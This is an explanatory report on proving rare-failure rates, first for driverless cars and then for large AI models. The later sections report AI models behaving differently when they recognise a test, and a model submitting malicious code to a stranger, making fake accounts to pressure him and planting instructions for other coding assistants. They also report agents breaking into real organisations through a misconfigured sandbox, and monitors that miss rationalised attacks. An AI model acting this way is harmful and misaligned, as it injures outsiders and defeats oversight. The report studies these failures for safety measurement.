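Road vehicles have a looser target than airliners. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour that is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, slightly too high to count as ultra-high reliability. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. By the 3.0/λ rule, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report appeared, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

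Driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, and people will want to know whether they are safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Suppose they kill 20 per cent fewer people per mile. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

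*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for a car much safer than a human driver. For a car 80 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock's simpler comparison formula gives a required distance of 78 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a car with a perfect record needs 275 million. The 275 million figure does not depend on the approximation.

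An assessor with a strong prior could accept fewer miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to this case. If the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target requires, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that they meet the target. The miles only have to halve the assessor's doubt, from 10 per cent to 5. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so most of the assurance comes from the prior.

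### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July.

The record is strongest on injuries. El Español gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That implies about 180 such crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 15 per cent. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent rarer, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for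 human drivers. Even with so few crashes, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is less than a seventh of the human rate.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate them. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the 95 per cent upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the 2013 national death rate. The limit rises to 1.7 if one was fatal and to 2.9 if all three were. The national rate is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it. The mileage is therefore not yet enough to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although the figures for serious crashes make it likely.

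Two other analyses also found fewer injuries with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of more than 56 million driverless miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared crash rates over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

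The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human rate. It raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. It also adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, but cannot match the time of day. The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison can only show whether Waymo's cars are safer than present traffic, not whether they are safer than a sober driver in a new car.

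Empty cars could also lower Waymo's injury rate without safer driving, because they have no occupants to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Airbag deployments provide a check, since airbags can go off whether or not anyone is hurt. In the figures to March 2026, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 per cent rarer than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries. Empty seats therefore probably explain little of the difference.

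The results cover five urban areas with almost no snow and exclude freeways, while Waymo already operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic. The whole record also falls far short of demonstrating ultra-high reliability. At 25 miles an hour, the upper limit on the rate of serious crashes is about 7 × 10^-7 per hour, roughly 700 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

### Many kinds of rare event

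Crashes seldom go unnoticed. A federal order requires Waymo to report any physical contact, and its cars were involved in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But a car can make a dangerous mistake without crashing. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, thinks the current system of data collection is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

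More detailed logs help only if they record the right details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or overrides it. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor cannot tell these apart, and Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can give a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Sorting the failures is also hard, because when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether one would have happened without the braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that by simulation.

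Koopman has long stressed that dangerous surprises on the road come in a great many kinds, each rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each causes a fatal crash once in 100 billion miles. Together they cause one every 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers. A fleet that drives a billion miles will have about ten fatal crashes, almost certainly all of different kinds. If engineers fix all ten causes perfectly, they remove 1 per cent of the risk. If one kind of surprise had caused all ten crashes, a single fix would have removed all of it.

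The total rate is the same in both cases, so a crash count from the same roads is a fair guide to either. The difference matters when the company relies on learning from its mistakes, or when it moves to a new city, where the fleet may meet hundreds of kinds of unexpected situation that were missing from its old record.

### Building confidence in stages

Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that only large-scale use can show how safe a driverless car is, but that nobody can justify such use until its safety is known. They propose that developers base the decision to deploy on a combination of validation, sound engineering, feedback after release and a strong safety culture.

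Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast a developer may expand a vehicle's use. Their method quantifies a suggestion Rushby and colleagues made for aircraft, that each period of safe use should justify the next. It starts from a probability that the vehicle has no dangerous fault and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

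Suppose that probability is 92 per cent, and a regulator wants at least a 95 per cent chance of no accident in the next period. Vehicles that have run without an accident for a given amount of time may then run for five times that amount. Bishop and colleagues call this allowance the confidence horizon. A fleet of fixed size may run for another ten months after two months without an accident, or another five years after one year.

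A growing fleet uses up the allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. The allowance multiplies total use by six, so it multiplies the calendar time by √6, or 2.45. After one safe year, the fleet may run for another 1.45 years. This is true for any constant rate of production, but a sudden increase shortens the time. In one example, a company runs five vehicles in a mine or factory for two years and then adds ten a month. The further time the fleet may run falls to ten months. If the company adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it never falls below about 15 months.

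With 92 per cent confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous fault, the chance of an accident over all the stages together is at most 8 per cent. Staging makes it more likely that the fleet is still small when a fault is discovered, though it doesn't make a faulty vehicle safe.

The early stages of operation mostly expose the worst designs. In an example from Strigini (2025), one new airliner type in ten has an accident on one flight in a hundred, and the rest on no more than one in 10 million. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk on a new type's next flight falls from about 10^-3 to 1.5 × 10^-7. If the bad types had an accident on one flight in 10,000 instead, the same 1,000 flights would reduce the risk by only about a tenth.

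Bishop and colleagues do not expect an assessor to believe that a driverless car for public roads has no faults, because its software is too complex and relies on machine learning. They start instead from a belief that its accident rate is very low. If an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre and wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident, the next period of driving can be about three times as long as all past driving. One test car that has driven safely for a month justifies three cars for the next month, and then nine for the month after. This approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

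Beyond that, even a good car will have accidents. A car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million miles has a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first 10 million, and an even chance by 70 million. Under this method, any accident removes all confidence in the car. That is sensible in the first 100,000 miles, when an accident would be a strong sign that something was wrong, but too harsh later. Once a fleet has had many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate, but in 2022 Bishop and colleagues had no method for a fleet that had had only one or two.

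### What a software update does to the record

Developers of driverless cars update their software often, and strictly speaking each update ends one record and starts another. Waymo's 271 million miles since 2019 were driven with a mixture of versions. If the company replaced its software every month and assessors counted only the current version, each version would drive about 17 million miles, at 50 million miles a quarter. At Waymo's present injury crash rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have 63, which is still convincing. But a month without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal crash rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human death rate.

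To do better, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If that were certain, every old mile would count, and Bishop and colleagues note that any error would be on the side of caution. Waymo's figures give some support for this belief. The totals to March and to June 2026 imply roughly 25 injury crashes in the latest 50 million miles, or 0.5 per million, compared with 0.71 per million before. But a three-month average could hide one bad release that the company soon withdrew.

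An assessor can rarely be certain that a change has not made a system worse, so researchers have asked how much the old evidence is worth when there is some doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a different setting, but the same reasoning applies to changed software. In its example, the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident in the vehicle and 90 per cent confident that it will do no worse in the new setting, where difficult situations are less common. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 per cent with no evidence from the old setting, and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from it. Adding more old scenarios brings almost no further gain, because they can show that the vehicle was safe before the change but not whether the change made it worse.

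Updates that repair faults should reduce the risk over time. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that if developers have some chance of removing the responsible defect after each accident or near miss, the total number of accidents over a system's life has an upper limit. That limit depends on the number of defects, so it is little reassurance if Koopman is right about how many kinds of surprise there are. Bishop and colleagues also warn that the failure rate of a machine learning system may rise and fall with successive repairs instead of steadily declining.

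## Why is the problem harder for large AI models?

Developers of large AI models also publish tests in which nothing went wrong. One comes from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop a model from secretly working against its instructions. After this training, OpenAI's o4-mini did no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of a model on a prompt or task), according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026).

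If each rollout is an independent trial, dividing 3.0 by 2,800 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate of 0.00107, or about one failure in 930 rollouts. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 1,070 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but this test cannot show that. A model that failed once in a million rollouts would have a 99.7 per cent chance of passing the same test, and would fail about once a day at the same level of use.

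Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion rollouts takes about 3 billion rollouts without a failure, and even that rate may not be low enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluators typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service handle billions a day. A model used a billion times a day would have ten times as many uses in one day as Littlewood and Strigini's 1,000 aircraft have flight hours in 30 years. For a 90 per cent chance of a year without a failure, the model's failure probability would have to be below about 3 × 10^-13 per use.

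Larger tests have the same difficulty when failures are rarer. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model to compare secret passwords safely. Two thousand rollouts usually produced no failures either before or after the training, so the researchers could not tell whether it had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts to find out.

The limit of one in 930 also assumes that every rollout starts from a fresh prompt. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a bad output, and say that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. If testers ran 100 prompts 28 times each, and one in 50 possible prompts always caused a failure, the test would have a 13 per cent chance of finding no failures.

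The arithmetic is the same as for an airliner. The assumptions behind it fare differently.

| Assumption | Flight control software | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know the mix of inputs, and it is stable | Hard to estimate precisely, but physics and procedures limit it | Users can ask for anything, change their habits and attack |
| The system behaves in tests as in service | The same input in the same state gives the same output | The model can often tell a test from real use |
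| The oracle catches failures | A specification says what is correct | There is no full specification, and another model is often the judge |
| Failures are independent | Plausible if the system resets after each use | Copies share the same tendencies and can affect one another |
| The system stays the same | Developers control and recheck every change | A new version may arrive every few months |

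### Users who change and users who attack

OpenAI has tried to draw its test inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After the new model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

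For GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked for accounted for an error of at most about 2.5 times, which is tolerable for a rate of one in a thousand. But the largest error was a factor of 21, mostly because the test setup did not match the real one. Williams and colleagues also warn that new tools or uses could change the mix of conversations much more. An error too small to notice in common kinds of misbehaviour could determine whether a claim of one in a billion is true.

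Attackers make the problem harder because they choose inputs that cause failures. Evidence from past use still applies when use changes only if no situation becomes much more common, and an attacker can make an extremely rare prompt as common as they like. Jones and colleagues found that a model can give harmful instructions in response to prompts it almost always refuses, if someone repeats them often enough. A prompt that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 3,000. Testers can simulate attackers, but the result applies only to the attacks they thought of. Jones and colleagues, for example, considered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies.

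### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a flight control program processes a simulated sensor reading exactly as it would a real one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations and coding work. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model they tried from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

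Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without a prompt. This assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

Some tests are much easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve this. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still judged the setting to be a test 15 to 55 per cent of the time.

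If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, this affects the calculation in the same way as a poor oracle. If recognition prevents a share s of the failures that would otherwise happen in the test, the number of clean rollouts needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The value of s is unknown. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for deception and similar misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of rollouts. If s were 0.268, the upper limit on the failure rate from 2,800 clean rollouts would rise from one in 930 to one in 680. If s were 0.989, the share of tests that GPT-5.2 could identify when asked, the limit would be about one in ten. If s were 1, no number of clean rollouts would be evidence about real use.

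A model's written reasoning cannot settle which value is right, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites anti-scheming tests in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The same paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

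The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem while investigating an incident in one of its own hacking exercises. In July 2026 it ran the exercise 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, according to Cyber Daily, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him to accept it.

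For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would try something similar. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the 200-fold fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

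A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in service, if it treats the consequences as unreal. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Test results may therefore either overstate or understate a model's reliability.

### A test that reached the real internet

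A test environment has to prevent the system's failures from causing harm outside the test. Aircraft simulators do this easily, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. An AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, may do real damage if its simulated network turns out to be connected to a real one.

This happened in 2026, when Anthropic's models were attempting hacking exercises in an environment that should have been sealed off. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to PBS, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

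The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a campaign of 3 billion rollouts would include about 128,000 break-ins. Such a campaign would probably not consist of hacking exercises, and Anthropic could fix the connection, so this is not a forecast. But a very long test of a capable agent gives its rare failures many chances to occur, so the testers must show that their containment is at least as reliable as they want to claim the agent is.

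The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds to prevent misuse. Removing these safeguards helps testers see what a model can do, but the failure rate they measure is for a different system from the one Anthropic sells.

### Judging the answers

Nobody has written down everything that a general-purpose assistant should and should not do, so evaluators list kinds of misbehaviour and look for each. Williams and colleagues describe one that was missing from the list until GPT-5.1 appeared, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They calculate that their automated audit would have found it before release. But this fault was fairly common, and they designed the audit to detect only new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003 per cent of conversations. At a million conversations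 a day, a fault at that threshold would occur about 30 times a day.

People cannot read billions of rollouts, so another model usually judges them. The judge misses some failures, which lengthens the test, as with any imperfect oracle. It also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good rollout in 10,000, a test of 3 billion produces 300,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, people would need 25,000 hours to check them, and every check must be right, because one real failure among the flagged rollouts would end the clean run.

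A judge that reads the model's reasoning may also accept a bad excuse. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It justified this partly by noting that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because similar reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

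A judge can identify failures very accurately when they are narrowly defined. Reichherzer and colleagues asked their model for a single line of code and used a simple program to detect the insecure version. There is no such check for whether a model causes a catastrophe.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of an AI model share its learned tendencies, just as copies of a conventional program share its faults. A failure that is rare across all uses may be almost certain in one situation. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it up to 16 additional pieces of evidence that its target was a real person who was not part of the exercise. It continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

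When the same model had several of those pieces of evidence and was asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Its answers therefore did not reliably predict its actions, and a test that only asked questions would have missed the failure.

Copies of a model share tendencies, so their failures come in clusters. Suppose a model is used a million times a day and fails on average once in a million uses. It might fail about once a day, or all 365 of a year's failures might happen on one day, when a new website or piece of software puts hundreds of copies in the same awkward situation. The average rate is the same, but in the second case a test with inputs from any other day would find no failures.

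Copies can also affect one another. During AISI's incident, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants by planting instructions for them in text they might read. If the assistants are copies of one model, a message that misleads one will probably mislead many. A test that runs each copy alone cannot measure this spread.

### A new version every two months

OpenAI's study covered four versions of the model behind ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. To finish 3 billion rollouts on one version before the next replaced it, testers would need to run 50 million a day.

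How often one version of a model misbehaves in common ways is a fair guide to how often the next version will. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and nine of them changed in frequency by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The frequency of rarer and more serious misbehaviour can change much faster. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent.

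GPT-5.5's clean record was weak evidence even about its own intentions, because its stated reason for holding back was mostly that the attack would run into practical obstacles, not that it was forbidden or harmful. A more capable successor can overcome such obstacles. An assessor of a conventional program may worry that an update has introduced a fault, whereas an improvement in an AI model's skill can expose a tendency it already had.

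### Where AI models are easier to test

Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a short reply takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies could produce 3 billion replies in about 35 days. But if each rollout is an hour of agent work, 3 billion rollouts take 342,000 years in total, the same as the flight control test, and finishing within a year would need 342,000 copies.

Testers can also save a conversation with a model and rerun it from the same point as often as they like, changing one detail, as AISI did with Mythos 5. Accident investigators cannot rerun a flight with the same crew to find out which warning would have made a difference.

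The largest advantage is that testers can sometimes read a probability without counting failures. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the fact that the probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

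P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A reply of nine tokens, each with a 10 per cent chance, has a probability of 10^-9. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate this in one pass, whereas seeing the reply by chance would take about a billion rollouts. Researchers have used this calculation to estimate rare failures with far fewer rollouts. No comparable calculation exists for a conventional program that has never failed.

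However, multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the probability of only one wording of one reply to one prompt. Jones and colleagues found it efficient to measure the probability of a specific harmful sentence, but caution that this may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful harmful instructions, which it could phrase in many ways. Whether an agent fails also depends on how websites, programs and people respond, and the model's token probabilities give no information about how likely those responses are.

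## Can rare AI failures be measured without waiting for them?

Researchers can now measure some rare AI failures without waiting for them. A tester who can read a language model's token probabilities can alter the model so that it fails often, collect the failures, and calculate how likely the original model was to produce each one. The best of these methods have estimated failure rates near one in a billion from a few hundred replies, after using tens of thousands more to prepare the altered model. The failures in those tests were harmless stand-ins, such as using a particular word, because the researchers needed events simple enough to check the estimates.

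### Sampling from an altered model

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Fix a prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the original model answers it with the reply x. Let q(x) be the probability that the altered copy gives the same reply, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The tester draws k replies from the altered copy and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

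where the sum runs over the k replies. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a reply. If the altered copy writes a failing reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Both probabilities come from multiplying the token probabilities along the reply. Engineers who test conventional software on difficult inputs seldom have such a ratio.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million replies to some prompt. The altered copy fails once in ten, and every failing reply is 100,000 times as likely as before. In 1,000 rollouts the tester sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10^-5, so the estimate is

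(1/1,000) × 100 × 10^-5 = 10^-6,

give or take about 10 per cent. Seeing 100 failures from the original model would take about 100 million rollouts.

The calculation goes wrong, with no sign of it in the data, if the altered copy rarely or never fails in some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each once in two million replies. The alteration raises the first rate to one in ten but lowers the second to one in ten million. A test of 1,000 rollouts again finds about 100 failures, all of the first kind, each with a weight of 5 × 10^-6. The estimate is 5 × 10^-7, which is half the true rate. The usual 95 per cent interval, from 4.1 × 10^-7 to 5.9 × 10^-7, excludes the true rate.

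The estimate is still correct on average, because rare overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates. About one test in 10,000 will include a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 5 makes the estimate about 5,000 times too high. But a tester who runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure.

Long replies make the weights harder to control, because a weight is a product of one ratio per token. If two failing 50-token replies differ by 20 per cent in their average ratio per token, their weights differ by a factor of about 9,000. A good altered copy therefore has to make failures common while keeping their relative frequencies close to those in the original.

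### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Recent work on language models began with random inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often inputs from a known distribution would lead a model that always picks its most probable next token to produce a particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the weaknesses of Wu and Hilton's two approaches. One approach searched for inputs that trigger the token and reweighted them. For the rarest tokens it often found none, and so gave an estimate of zero. The other recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, then split each input's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned n samples into n², but it treated the two parts as independent and tended to overestimate the rates of rare events.

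A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models, without using tricks to get round the training. A separate model judged the replies. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully in one reply made of the most probable tokens, and the share it answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 random replies.

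| Model | One reply | At least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. It would also suggest that Llama-3.1-8B refuses nearly everything, although the model eventually gave a harmful answer to three quarters of the requests.

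Angell and colleagues used activation steering to build unsafe copies of the model without drawing 10,000 replies every time. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the weights more uneven.

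To limit this, they could mix some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's at each token, and switch back to the original model altogether after the first few tokens. After the switch, the copy and the original give the same probabilities, so the remaining tokens no longer affect the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

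With 1,000 replies from the steered copy, the estimates for most requests agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability around 10^-4. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. The method saved more samples on flattery, the rarer of the two.

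The method can produce estimates far below 10^-4, but direct sampling could not confirm them. Angell and colleagues left out of the check every request that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000, which was 26 per cent of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. Even a request with one harmful reply in 10,000 is a weak reference, because the true probability of a harmful reply could be anywhere from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4.

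### Training a copy to fail

Steering needs examples of the failure, which nobody has if the failure has never happened. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the altered copy towards the failure using a stand-in score. The score must be high for replies close to the failure, and the tester must be able to calculate it even when no failure occurs. For the event "the reply contains the word *sorceress*", the score is the log-probability that the copy gives that word, averaged over positions.

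The training repeats the following steps 300 times.

1. The current copy writes 128 replies.
2. The method adjusts the copy's parameters to raise the score, with a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original's.
3. If the weights of the replies have become too uneven, the method strengthens the penalty. If they are very even, it relaxes it.

The tester then freezes the copy, draws fresh replies and applies the importance sampling formula.

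Checking an estimate of 10^-9 to within about 10 per cent by counting would take about 10^11 rollouts, so Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. To find how often a word appears, they let the original model write ordinary replies and added up the probability it assigned to that word at each position until the word appeared. Every reply therefore contributes to the estimate, even though the word almost never appears. For the rarest events, these reference values had a standard error of about 1 per cent.

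The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. For words that appear in a 50-token reply from GPT-2 with a probability between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the trained copy needed about 1,100 replies to put 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while counting would have needed 92 million. Counting would have used over 900 times as much computing as the method, even with training included. With 128 replies per estimate and events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, 95 per cent of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

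The training wastes computing when the event is common. Yang and colleagues estimated how often three words appear in a given order. Their method used about 59 times as much computing as counting when this happened about once in 400 replies, but 35 times less when it happened about once in 800,000. Estimating how often the words appear in any order was harder, because the copy has to cover every possible order.

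Accuracy also fell at very low probabilities. For one token with a probability near 10^-10, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, an error that would make a system look safer than it is. Yang and colleagues explain that training can concentrate the copy on a few easily found ways of producing the event. Other ways then become rarer in the copy's replies, so they are missing from the samples. The weights can look even in every batch while an important group of failures never appears.

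The choice of score matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A score that rewards any delete command would also favour attempts without the permissions, but this only wastes samples. A score that omits some of the ways to destroy the data could lead to an underestimate of the failure rate, and the penalty cannot correct for the omission.

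### Undoing the safety training

A developer often has a model from before safety training and one from after it, and the difference between them shows which way the training pushed. Reichherzer and colleagues use this difference to make the failure common again. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log-probability in the earlier model minus its log-probability in the safety-trained one. They define a family of models by

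log p_α(u) = log p_earlier(u) + α × d(u) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before that training. Larger values exaggerate the reversal of safety training. In the password example, 1,024 rollouts at α = 4.5 produced 124 insecure answers.

From those 124 failures they can estimate the failure rates of both real models in two ways. One is importance sampling. The other is to extend a straight line, because the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in proportion to α until failures become very common. The token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure becomes more or less likely as α changes. The average of these changes is the slope s of the line, so the estimate for another value β is

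P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α) × s).

Suppose the failure rate falls fivefold for each unit of α. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units from the measurement, so its estimated rate is 0.121/5^5.5, or about 1.7 × 10^-5. If the true factor were six, the rate would be 2.7 times lower, so a modest error in the slope can matter when extrapolating this far.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the straight-line estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates in versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. In 37 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The researchers required at least five failures in each direct count, so the rarest rates were a few in 100,000. Of the 41 rates, 29 were for short expressions, where a failure takes a single form, and 12 were for longer functions, which can be insecure in several ways.

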